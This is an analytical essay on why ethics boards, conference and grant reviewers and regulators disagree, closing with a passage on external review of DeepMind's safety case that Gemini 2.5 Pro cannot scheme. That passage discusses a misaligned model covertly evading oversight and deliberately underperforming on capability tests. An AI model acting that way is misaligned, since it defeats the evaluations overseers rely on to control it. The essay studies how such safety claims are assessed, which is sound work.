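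A frightening experience can affect a board much as a precedent does. Several boards in Klitzman's study seemed to have become more cautious because federal officials had audited their institutions or shut down research there, or because they feared this would happen. Boards have more reason to fear approving a harmful study, which may lead to an investigation, than delaying a useful one, which mostly annoys researchers. Klitzman also suspects that boards prefer to do their own reviews partly because they want control, and possibly because they worry about liability. One administrator said, "we don't like other people telling us how to run our own shop".

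Yet in *The Ethics Police?* (Klitzman, 2011), many of the same interviewees said they had little power because they were "merely following the regulations". Shah's survey shows how much room those regulations leave for judgment. Members who don't think they are using discretion have no reason to check whether another board would use it differently.

### Do communities really differ?

A standard argument for local review is that communities have different values, which a distant board would not know. Klitzman's interviewees often made this argument, but none gave a clear example, even though they all preferred local review to central review and so had good reason to offer one.

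The closest example of a difference in values came from a chair in a rural area who found it harder to recruit volunteers there than in the city where he had trained. But he blamed unfamiliarity with research and the three-hour drive some people would have to make to take part. Klitzman's interviews were originally about research integrity, so a study designed to look for differences in values might find some. Still, it is telling that 46 people with a stake in the argument could not produce a clear case.

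Local knowledge can help a board spot problems in a study. One board reviewed a study meant to teach parenting skills to young mothers who had no help from older relatives. The researchers had chosen a hospital that accepted only private-pay patients, while the mothers who could benefit most were poor and went to clinics. The protocol did not mention this, but the board knew the hospital and asked the researchers to offer the study elsewhere too.

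It is harder to say whether disagreement is a fault when it arises because a board knows the researchers. At one institution, a vice-dean tried to persuade the board to look favourably on his study, and the board then examined his later submissions more cautiously. That caution may have been sensible, but a board that didn't know him would probably have given him an easier review.

### What the application leaves out

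Boards can also disagree because only some of them notice that an application is incomplete. In the herbal medicine exercise, nine of the fifteen committees commented on how clear the insurance information was. Phoning the researchers might have settled the matter for all fifteen.

Gaps that no board would notice are more dangerous. In *IRB Decision-Making with Imperfect Knowledge*, Anderson and DuBois (2012) give the example of Ellen Roche, a 24-year-old who died in 2001 after taking part in an asthma centre's study at Johns Hopkins University. The study was meant to explain how airways work, not to treat her. The board had not required a systematic review of earlier research, which might have revealed the danger. A second board with the same papers and habits could easily have agreed with the first and missed the same danger.

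### Four kinds of cause

These causes need different remedies, so it is useful to sort them by what would make the disagreement go away.

| Kind of cause | Example | What could reduce the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Information gaps | Whether a hospital accepts poor patients | Fuller applications, data on risks, questions to the researchers |
| Differing interpretations | Whether "daily life" means a typical child's life | A ruling on what the term means, with worked examples |
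| Differing values | Whether opt-out consent is acceptable | Argument, or an authority entitled to settle the question |
| Chance | Which members attend and what they raise first | More reviewers, or a second review |

Most of the causes fit under more than one heading. Membership, for example, affects what a board knows, what it values and, when attendance varies, how much its decisions depend on chance. Fear of an audit can make a board read "minimal risk" more strictly, and it can also make members care more about avoiding blame than about helping future patients.

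A single disagreement can also have several causes. Two chairs who rate the allergy test differently may disagree about how much it upsets children. They may agree on that but differ on whether the test counts as "routine". Or they may agree on both and differ on whether anyone should cause a healthy child needless discomfort for the sake of science.

A better survey could separate these possibilities. It could ask the chairs for a rating, give them data on children's anxiety and ask again, then tell them how to read "routine" and ask a third time. Any remaining disagreement would be due to values or chance, and asking the same chairs again a few months later would show roughly how much was chance. Shah and colleagues asked only once, so they measured only the total disagreement.

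The wrong remedy can waste a lot of effort. More data would not have persuaded the committees in the WHEAT exercise that rejected opt-out consent on principle. Adding reviewers reduces the role of chance, but it would not have helped Ellen Roche if none of them had looked for the earlier research.

### The case for consistency

Trace and Kolstoe give three reasons to worry about inconsistency. Participants may be treated unequally, and researchers may have to delay or change their studies for arbitrary reasons. A committee that refuses a study on grounds other committees don't share may also be acting on intuition instead of common principles.

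The ventilation trial described earlier is an example of unequal treatment. One of its sixteen boards waived informed consent, so whether a patient had that protection depended on which hospital the ambulance went to. The Petrie-Flom Center's post gives an example of arbitrary delay, in which a research team reported spending over $100,000 in staff time, mostly on going back and forth with local boards that wanted their own boilerplate in the consent forms.

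*Are the criteria for approval sufficient to protect research participants* (2022), published by the commercial review company WCG, applies a standard from quality control, that a good process should give nearly the same output for the same input. By that standard, decisions should not vary substantially with who sits on the board, which meeting the protocol is reviewed at, or where it falls on the agenda.

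This is hard to dispute for the agenda. The board's make-up is a harder case, since the Common Rule requires mixed membership, presumably because it matters who the members are. Even if the purpose of that requirement is to make sure every board considers the same issues, two properly mixed boards seem unlikely to agree on questions that divide laypeople.

### The case for tolerating disagreement

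Griffen Allen takes the opposing view in *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?*, from the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics, arguing that reasonable people can weigh the same risks and benefits differently. Variation, Allen argues, is not automatically a problem if boards are trying in good faith to meet the same general standard. On this view, a board owes applicants and participants a fair procedure, with competent members who make an honest effort to protect people, but its verdicts don't have to match those of every other board.

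Allen thinks the real problem is secrecy, because even a thoughtful disagreement looks arbitrary to outsiders if boards don't publish their reasons. He suggests that boards routinely review each other's work and open their decisions to public comment.

One of Allen's examples is weaker than the general argument. He imagines one board that serves soldiers and another that serves elderly people, and points out that soldiers may care more about losing the ability to exercise strenuously. But these boards are judging different risks to different people, and a single board with good information about both groups could reach the same two answers. The example therefore doesn't show that boards should be free to differ about the same people.

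Disagreement may also be harder to avoid, and more useful, when a field is new. *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards* (Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 1993) asked whether anyone should expect consistent standards in fields that were constantly changing, such as AIDS research at the time. If every board had to follow the first one that ruled on a new kind of study, an early mistake could spread to all of them.

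### Discretion or a code?

Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019), in *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, describe a "decision-maker's dilemma" facing people who regularly make complex moral decisions. Deciding by algorithm guarantees consistency but leaves out many morally relevant factors, while using discretion allows for those factors but produces inconsistent decisions. Friesen and colleagues compare ethics review with criminal sentencing, where judges face the same choice, and favour discretion, with safeguards to improve consistency.

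The comparison between boards and judges works well when two cases look alike on paper but differ in an important detail. A judge or a board might notice the detail, while a fixed rule would not account for it. The comparison is less convincing for duplicate reviews, in which several boards review the same study. Apart from local conditions, the study's morally relevant features are the same each time, so sensitivity to those features can't explain why the boards disagree. Anyone defending this disagreement must also argue that there are several acceptable ways to weigh the same features.

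Moore and Donnelly (2018), in *The job of ‘ethics committees’*, argue instead that boards should only check whether a proposal is consistent with an established code, not judge whether it is ethically acceptable. An authority could give a board either job, but the two can conflict, since a proposal may comply with the code and still be wrong, or break the code and be harmless. Moore and Donnelly would also change boards' names and the expertise they recruit to fit the narrower job.

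They give three grounds, which they call practicality, publicity and separation of powers. The publicity argument is roughly that researchers can read a code in advance but can't know the board members' own moral views. The separation of powers argument is that the people who write the rules should not also apply them. A board that judges ethics directly must be free to improve its standards in the middle of a review, so it ends up both writing the rules and applying them.

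In *The job of ‘ethics committees’ should be ethically informed code consistency review*, Holm (2016) calls the separation of powers argument fundamentally flawed. As his title suggests, he would keep the code but have boards apply it with ethical understanding. In *The goodness of ethics in research ethics review*, Rhodes (2016) concedes that boards would disagree less if they only checked proposals against regulations. She thinks this matters little compared with the value of ethical review, because regulations are general and a study can break the wording of a rule without being unethical.

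Schaefer (2016), in *Code-consistent ethics review*, proposes a compromise. A board would reject any study that violates the code, whatever its members think. It could also reject a study that complies with the code if the members find it unethical. The two rules would not conflict, because codes mostly specify when a board must reject a study and rarely when it must approve one.

Schaefer says this is safer than using the code alone, because a study has to pass two tests. It is safer for participants, but the second test can also block good research, and Shah and colleagues find both wrongly approving a study and wrongly rejecting one ethically troubling. The compromise also does little for consistency, since boards could still disagree about every study the code permits.

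Shah's survey poses a practical difficulty for Moore and Donnelly because the chairs surveyed were already applying a code. They had three categories from a federal regulation, and 62% said they relied a great deal on its definition of minimal risk, but they still split almost evenly on electromyography. A code makes boards agree only if its terms settle the case, and Schaefer points out that most existing codes would need substantial rewriting to remove the discretion they now give boards. Trace and Kolstoe add that new research keeps raising problems that the code's writers did not foresee.

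### Which disagreements can be defended

The argument from reasonable disagreement is strongest when boards differ over values, and both know the facts and can explain their decisions. The split over opt-out consent is probably the best example. Differences that reflect real local conditions are also easy to defend, as with the hospital that took only private patients, though a central board could make the same decision if it knew the facts.

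Differences in interpretation are defensible only while a rule's meaning is open. Chairs could reasonably disagree about what "minor increase" meant, because nobody had defined it, but the 10% who counted payment as a benefit went against published guidance. Allen also does not defend disagreement that comes from ignorance of the rules, conflicts of interest, or a board consistently underrating risk.

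Reasonable disagreement doesn't excuse missing information that a board could have asked for, or a verdict that would have been different if another member had attended. It also doesn't excuse the incomplete consent forms in the ventilation trial, since there is no sign that the boards left anything out on principle.

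## Do other expert panels agree more?

When separate groups of scientists judged the same paper or grant application, they agreed about as poorly as ethics committees do on contentious studies. Drug regulators and the evaluators who certify aircraft software seem to agree more, but the evidence for that is weaker, and some of the agreement is probably because only certain submissions reach a second panel.

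### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran a kind of experiment that is rare in ethics review. The organisers picked about 10% of submitted papers at random and had two separate committees review each one. The committees' decisions helped determine which papers were accepted. In 2021 the committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper. Each committee usually had at least three reviewers, who scored the paper, and an area chair, a more senior researcher who recommended accepting or rejecting it.

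The 2014 figures below come from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), and the 2021 figures come from *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The kappas are calculated from the counts.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
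| Committees split | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

About half the accepted papers would have been different if another committee had chosen them. That is still more agreement than chance would produce, since two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would reject 77% of each other's choices. The 2014 figure is imprecise. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have accepted between 38% and just over 60% of the first committee's choices.

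The British ethics committees that Angell and colleagues studied had a kappa of 0.286, and their verdicts differed in about 26% of pairs. The conference committees agreed only slightly more, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

Many of the splits were close calls. In 2021 the area chairs marked which of their recommendations could easily have gone the other way. If narrow disagreements count as agreement, the share of split decisions falls from 23% to 16%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed the chairs the other committee's reviews and asked for their views, but got answers for only 99 of the 203 papers. Of those who answered, 48% said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement, 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and 7% thought the other committee was right.

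Other splits are harder to dismiss. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two committees reached opposite decisions. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a closely related earlier paper that the other had missed. The organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw". They rejected four papers because of such flaws, including one that a committee had wanted to highlight at the conference. In two more cases, the committees could not agree whether a flaw was fatal.

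Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on about 96% of all papers because they flagged so few, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.11.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Cortes and Lawrence split the variation in reviewers' scores into three parts, much like the terms of the intraclass correlation (ICC). The variance was 1.28 from differences between papers, 0.24 from differences in how harshly reviewers marked, and 1.27 from reviewers' individual opinions of particular papers. The ICC for one reviewer is therefore 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27), or 0.46. Averaging three reviewers' scores raises it to 0.72.

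The NeurIPS organisers corrected for harsh and lenient marking, which is the easiest of these problems to correct. About half the variation in the corrected scores came from individual reviewers' opinions that the others did not share. In a simulation with three reviewers per paper and that much subjectivity, a second committee accepted just over 60% of the papers the first had accepted. The actual experiment found half, but the simulated figure is within its margin of error. Adding reviewers to the simulation increased agreement, with diminishing returns.

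Cortes and Lawrence, like Rosenfeld, warn that committees can be consistently wrong, for example if they all accept the papers with the most references. They add that varied mistakes may be better than consistent ones, because then no type of paper loses out every time.

They also tried to check whether the reviewers were right by comparing papers' scores with their citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation was not significant (0.05). Among the rejected papers that they could trace, it was weak but significant (0.22). They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, though, and acceptance itself may affect them. One rejected paper collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

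### Grant panels

Panels of scientists meet to discuss and score grant applications before the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds them. In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) set up four realistic panels with 42 experienced reviewers and gave them overlapping selections from 25 real cancer research applications. On each panel, three reviewers scored each application in advance, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed the better-scoring half, and every member gave a final score.

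Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Discussion raised average agreement within panels from 0.09 to 0.67, but average agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

One application shows how this can happen. Two panels each began with an average score of 3.0 for it. On one panel, the three assigned reviewers had settled on 4 when the chair remarked that their concerns were serious and that 4 was a very good score. All three changed to 5. The other panel's reviewers finished at 3.0.

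Agreement rose within panels partly because NIH expects the other members to score within the range that the assigned reviewers announce. The fall in agreement between panels was measured on only twelve applications and could be partly chance. Even so, the experiment supports the earlier point about ethics boards that a unanimous decision by one board is weak evidence of what another would decide.

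A 2018 paper by Pier and others analyzed 83 ratings of 25 NIH applications by 43 reviewers and estimated the reliability of a single rating at exactly 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that NIH had funded all 25 projects, some only after the applicants revised them. A low reliability estimate is expected when the submissions are all of similar quality.

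Erosheva and colleagues then calculated reliability for 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. It was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only about the best-scoring two-thirds, the estimate dropped to zero. This result probably exaggerates the problem, because they picked the best applications using the same scores whose reliability they were measuring. But their main criticism is right, and the zero should not be generalized to all grant review. It still matters to a funder that can pay for only a fraction of the good applications, because choosing among them is the hard part of its job.

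A much larger study suggests the NIH figures are fairly typical. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The ICC ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and from 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of an application's reviews. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

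Stable differences between reviewers, such as a habit of scoring further from the group, accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Removing all differences in leniency would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed about 15% more than average, possibly because specialists notice more things to argue about or because funders send them the hardest applications. In-depth reviews were associated with about 6% less disagreement.

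At least one study appears to be an exception. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among expert reviewers of proposals for a European Union research programme, even before the reviewers met. They suggest this may be partly because the proposals were generally good. They measured how far each score was from the average for that proposal, which can be a small distance simply because every proposal gets a similar score. One of the Norwegian funders had both the smallest distances and the lowest ICC of the four, because its reviewers gave similar scores even to different applications.

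### Drug regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) often judge the same medicines, and they usually seem to reach the same decision. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* (2020) describes close agreement between the two, especially since 2009. Every decision after the one on bevacizumab was the same or very similar.

The FDA and EMA reviews are not blind duplicates. For breast cancer drugs, the EMA's approval came a median of about 12 months after the FDA's, so the European reviewers often had time to learn what the FDA had decided. For all drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (2025) puts the average delay at only about a month, though it compares calendar years, not exact dates.

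The regulators agree less about the analysis behind an approval. *FDA first to global follow-on* (2026) covers cancer drugs approved through a fast-track route at the FDA and later by regulators elsewhere. In 19 of 28 European approvals (68%), the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one part of the analysis. Australia's regulator matched the FDA fully in 5 of 18 cases. In 9 of 15 cases, Japan's regulator used the same trials but approved the drug through its standard route. Like ethics boards, the regulators could reach the same decision in different ways.

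That comparison includes only drugs that the later regulator approved, so no refusal could have appeared in it. Other comparisons have a milder version of the same problem. A company that expects a refusal can withdraw its application or never file one, which leaves no second decision to compare with the first.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two regulators would both approve 70 of 100 drugs, both refuse 10, and split on the other 20, with each approving 10 that the other refuses. They agree on 80%, and kappa is 0.38. Now suppose companies drop the 10 drugs that both would refuse and, for 15 of the 20 disputed ones, apply only to the regulator that would approve. A researcher who compares the remaining 75 pairs of decisions finds 70 joint approvals and 5 splits. Agreement has risen to 93%, but kappa has fallen to about −0.03, because the sample no longer includes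 any drug that both regulators would refuse.

The increase comes entirely from leaving out drugs on which the regulators disagreed. If the companies had dropped only the hopeless drugs, agreement would have fallen slightly, to 78%, because the regulators agreed on those.

It is unclear how often this happens with real drugs. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* (2021) found that the EMA had not reviewed 7 of 87 cancer treatments that had accelerated approval from the FDA. But individual European countries had already approved two of the seven treatments, so the companies were not necessarily avoiding a refusal.

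*New drug submissions in Canada* (2023) is more useful because it counted rejected and withdrawn applications. It identified five drugs for which the Canadian and European regulators considered the same information. For two, the company withdrew its application in Canada while the EMA approved the drug. Five cases are too few to establish a rate of disagreement. But a comparison limited to final decisions would have missed both disagreements.

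Withdrawals can also distort the figures for conferences. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the organisers counted these as cases in which the committees agreed. Excluding the withdrawn papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 27%.

### Aircraft software and computer security

Software certification is probably the closest of these comparisons to reviewing an AI safety case, because evaluators have to decide whether a developer's evidence shows that a complex system is good enough. In *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019) compared DO-178C, the international standard for aircraft software, with Common Criteria, which covers the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. They read the standards and the critical literature, and interviewed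 18 people who worked with one scheme or the other.

The interviewees who worked with Common Criteria described noticeable differences between American and European practice and a lot of variation in judgments about complex systems. One said that an overseer without access to the design evidence could not tell a sound argument from a wrong one. The aviation interviewees were much more positive. One saw evaluators in different countries "as doing the same things".

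Ferreira and colleagues suggest that direct evidence may explain the difference. An evaluator who works from a program's code doesn't have to interpret a written description of it or trust that the description matches the program. Some aviation interviewees thought that safety properties could be assessed fairly objectively in the code, for example by measuring how much of it the tests run.

This is a conjecture, and some of the interviews count against it. A Common Criteria policymaker said his scheme had moved away from reviewing source code partly because "we had no sense of consistency". Aviation companies were also less open with their code than security companies. Some showed evaluators only small samples, and others let them test the software only from the outside.

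Detailed instructions and regular contact between evaluators explain the pattern at least as well. Aviation authorities publish papers on how to handle particular technologies, and evaluators from different countries meet every year and receive continuous training. Common Criteria increasingly specifies exactly which tests to run on each type of product. Incentives may matter too. Developers can choose which laboratory evaluates their product under Common Criteria, and critics say this rewards lenient laboratories.

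All of this evidence comes from interviews. Nobody in the study gave the same product to two evaluators and counted the differences. Five of the eight aviation interviewees were developers, including the one who said evaluators did the same things, while half of the ten Common Criteria interviewees were evaluators. Developers may see less of how evaluators differ. Consistency also wouldn't prove that the aviation standard works, and one critic whom Ferreira and colleagues quote calls belief in its effectiveness "superstition, not science or engineering".

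### What goes with agreement

These panels differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but a few features seem to matter.

The most plausible reason drug regulators agree more is that trials have a fixed endpoint. Researchers normally decide before a drug trial what they will measure, such as how long patients live, so two regulators start from the same number even if they interpret it differently. A NeurIPS reviewer has to combine originality, rigour, clarity and importance into one score. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers weigh these differently, and propose scoring each one separately and letting the committee decide how to combine them.

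Clear thresholds should help for similar reasons, and people have tried to write them down in many fields, including rating tools for clinical trials. But reviewers can still split if many submissions fall close to a threshold. The threshold's position also matters. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers that its committees wanted to highlight in 2021, one set of committees would have chosen 29 and the other 25, with three in common. That agreement is 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for the actual decisions.

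Direct evidence probably helps when evaluators know exactly what to look for. The policymaker's experience with source code suggests that, without instructions on what to look for, more evidence can just give evaluators more to disagree about.

Dialogue with the applicant does not reliably make reviewers agree more. Aviation evaluators get involved early and visit about three times a year, so developers can fix problems long before the final decision. At NeurIPS, authors could only respond to the reviews, and the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 to 0.586. In the WHEAT exercise, the ethics committees disagreed more after reading the researchers' answers. Dialogue may therefore produce agreement mainly when the applicant can and will change whatever the panel objects to. If an AI company kept revising its safety cases until reviewers were satisfied,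 it would also build up a long record of approvals, but that record would not show whether the reviewers would have agreed about the first drafts.

Finally, easy cases make any panel look consistent. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (2016), pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the weaker applications, but for only 33–35% of the best ones. This gap alone doesn't show that experts recognise bad work more reliably than good work, because when most applications fail, two reviewers will often agree on a failure by luck. NeurIPS showed the same pattern in 2021, when a second committee confirmed 85% of rejections and 49% of acceptances. Random decisions would have confirmed 77% and 23%, so both results are about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

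The NeurIPS design can also test automated reviewers, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, have already repeated it with language models.

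## What must a reviewer of an AI safety case judge?

A reviewer of an AI safety case must work out what the developer is claiming, check each step of the argument, and decide how much remaining doubt to accept. Competent reviewers could disagree at any of these points. A team of outsiders reviewed Google DeepMind's 2025 argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm, and published a detailed account of how they did so, which makes this case a good example.

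### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". In their sample case, the developer must show that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence, such as test results, supports the arguments. The scope sets out when the case applies. The sample case allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds that allowance.

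The claim in a safety case is about the outcome, so proof that the developer followed best practice is not enough. Reviewers test the argument by looking for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would invalidate one of its steps. For example, if a model deliberately did badly on a test of a dangerous ability, its low score would not show that it lacked the ability.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

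A model is scheming if it covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind set out its safety case on scheming in a May 2025 paper by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The top claim was that the model, when used inside the company, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". DeepMind did not try to show that the model had good goals, which is harder.

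The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting in which the model is running. In outline, DeepMind argued:

1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
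3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. To support the first, DeepMind cited research literature and its own threat modelling. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled employees to succeed.

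For the second premise, DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro had no successes in 50 trials on eight of the eleven awareness tests, and low success rates on three of the five stealth tests. Google concluded that it could still rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

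### How the outsiders reviewed it

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each worked about one day a week for three months, about four person-months in total. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end.

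They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of the paper's authors, Robin Bloomfield, had helped devise. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, explain that assessors using this method consider a case from three perspectives. They first examine the positive argument, then try to find and resolve defeaters, and finally decide whether to accept any remaining doubts. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

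Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then checked the scope and logic together, built its own model of the AI system, and brainstormed ways the system could lead to severe harm. Some members weighed the evidence while others challenged the theory behind the case. Finally, the team wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion.

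The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Barrett and colleagues recommend this attitude because it counters a developer's tendency to favour evidence for what it already believes. But it also affects the result, and a team asked instead whether the case was reasonable for its time might have been much easier on it.

### What is the case for, and what does it cover?

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research. Working separately, they came up with a total of fourteen possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. Google's documents were ambiguous. The company cited the safety case in its summary of the model's safety testing, but in its September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* it called its approach to misalignment exploratory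 and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

The team decided to apply the standards for a deployment decision. This probably determined much of what followed, since a company about to deploy a model needs to settle the undefined terms and unsolved problems that researchers can reasonably leave open.

The scope was also unclear. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. The top claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the text mostly discussed harm through scheming. DeepMind also wrote "almost certainly incapable" in the paper's abstract but the stronger "could not" in the diagram of the argument, so two reviewers could end up judging different claims.

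Reviewers could also disagree about how long the case should remain valid. DeepMind meant it to cover immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that developers constantly try to improve planning and other useful abilities that also contribute to stealth and situational awareness. They conclude that the case needs to specify what would make it expire.

### How much harm is "severe"?

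DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the exact threshold. Barrett and colleagues thought they could not review the case without a definition, so they defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

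The reviewers based these figures on a New York law and a British government scale, but other choices would have been defensible. The New York law sets its threshold at 50 people killed or severely injured, or $1 billion in damage. Buhl and colleagues give tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars as examples of catastrophic risk. An incident with 500 deaths would count under the reviewers' definition and the New York law but fall far below the examples from Buhl and colleagues.

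The definition also affects which evidence counts against the case. DeepMind had claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and Barrett and colleagues give two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The CrowdStrike crash meets the reviewers' threshold and Knight Capital's loss was less than half of it, but neither incident clearly "significantly harmed humanity".

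### Are the premises established?

Both incidents were also accidents, so a defender of DeepMind could say that they do not show what employees could do on purpose. Barrett and colleagues reply that neither mistake required exceptional stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls. This seems right as an objection to DeepMind's premise as worded, but it is weaker as evidence about deliberate sabotage, since two accidents do not show how often overseers would catch someone trying to cause harm.

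The reviewers also checked the evidence DeepMind had cited. DeepMind labelled the support for its premise about human oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph containing what they called "an intuitive analogy". DeepMind also cited two sources for its claim of an expert consensus on situational awareness. The reviewers thought these supported a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. One source also discussed ways a model could go wrong without any situational awareness.

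Under the first premise, a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm, so DeepMind has to show only that one is missing. Barrett and colleagues argue that a model with just one of them might still cause severe harm, in which case DeepMind would have to show that both are missing.

Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that the model lacks the required stealth, 80% sure that it lacks the required awareness, and thinks the two are independent. The reviewer should then be 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% sure that at least one is missing, but only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% sure that both are. Two people who interpret the test results the same way could therefore reach very different conclusions about safety if one thinks a single missing capability is enough and the other thinks both must be missing.

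### Do the test results carry over to deployment?

To weigh the evidence, the reviewers asked whether each result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They rated the support on a five-step scale, from strong confirmation down to disconfirmation, and published these ratings:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
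| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails these tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The reviewers largely accepted that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on DeepMind's tests. They were less willing to conclude that it lacked the underlying abilities, or that it would lack them in real use. The tests mostly examined the model alone, whereas a deployed system also has tools, memory, monitoring software and human supervisors. The reviewers divided the system into eleven components and thought the tests covered only one.

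Barrett and colleagues also thought the eleven awareness tests provided less evidence than they appeared to. They count about three distinct tests, because nine of the eleven checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete a task. A model might also fail a test because it is bad at using tools, even if it understands its situation.

Even within the team, the ratings were not entirely consistent. Barrett and colleagues describe two of the stealth tests as weak evidence for DeepMind's claim in one appendix and as weak evidence against it in another. The discrepancy makes little difference to the overall result, but it suggests that a second team could easily have rated some of the tests differently.

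The reviewers considered using numbers, and their method allows for it. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

A ratio of 2 doubles the odds that the claim is true. Ratios can be multiplied together if the pieces of evidence are independent, but the awareness tests overlap. Suppose each test had a ratio of 2 and a reviewer began with even odds. Eleven independent tests would multiply the odds by 2¹¹ = 2,048 and make the reviewer 99.95% confident. Three would multiply them by 8 and make the reviewer 89% confident.

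Barrett and colleagues declined to publish numbers for reasons like this. The probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Precise arithmetic also would not settle the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether their results carried over to deployment. The two people who weighed the evidence found that the exercise helped them structure their thinking, but they did not find its output directly useful. Withholding the numbers seems sensible, though with verbal ratings, one reviewer's "moderate" may be another's "weak".

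In their first counter-case, they go further and argue that no set of behavioural tests could be enough on its own for a decision this important. One reason is that a model might deliberately underperform, which DeepMind acknowledged but did not rule out. Another is that safety engineers typically want a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and no known method can demonstrate that by testing a system only from the outside.

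Rough arithmetic supports the second point. If Gemini 2.5 Pro failed an awareness test in all 50 of 50 independent trials, its true success rate could still be about 6%, since a model with that rate would fail all 50 about one time in twenty. To show a rate below one in a billion with the same confidence, DeepMind would need about three billion trials without a success. A reviewer who insists on that standard can reject any safety case built mainly on such tests before seeing the results.

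### Which doubts are acceptable?

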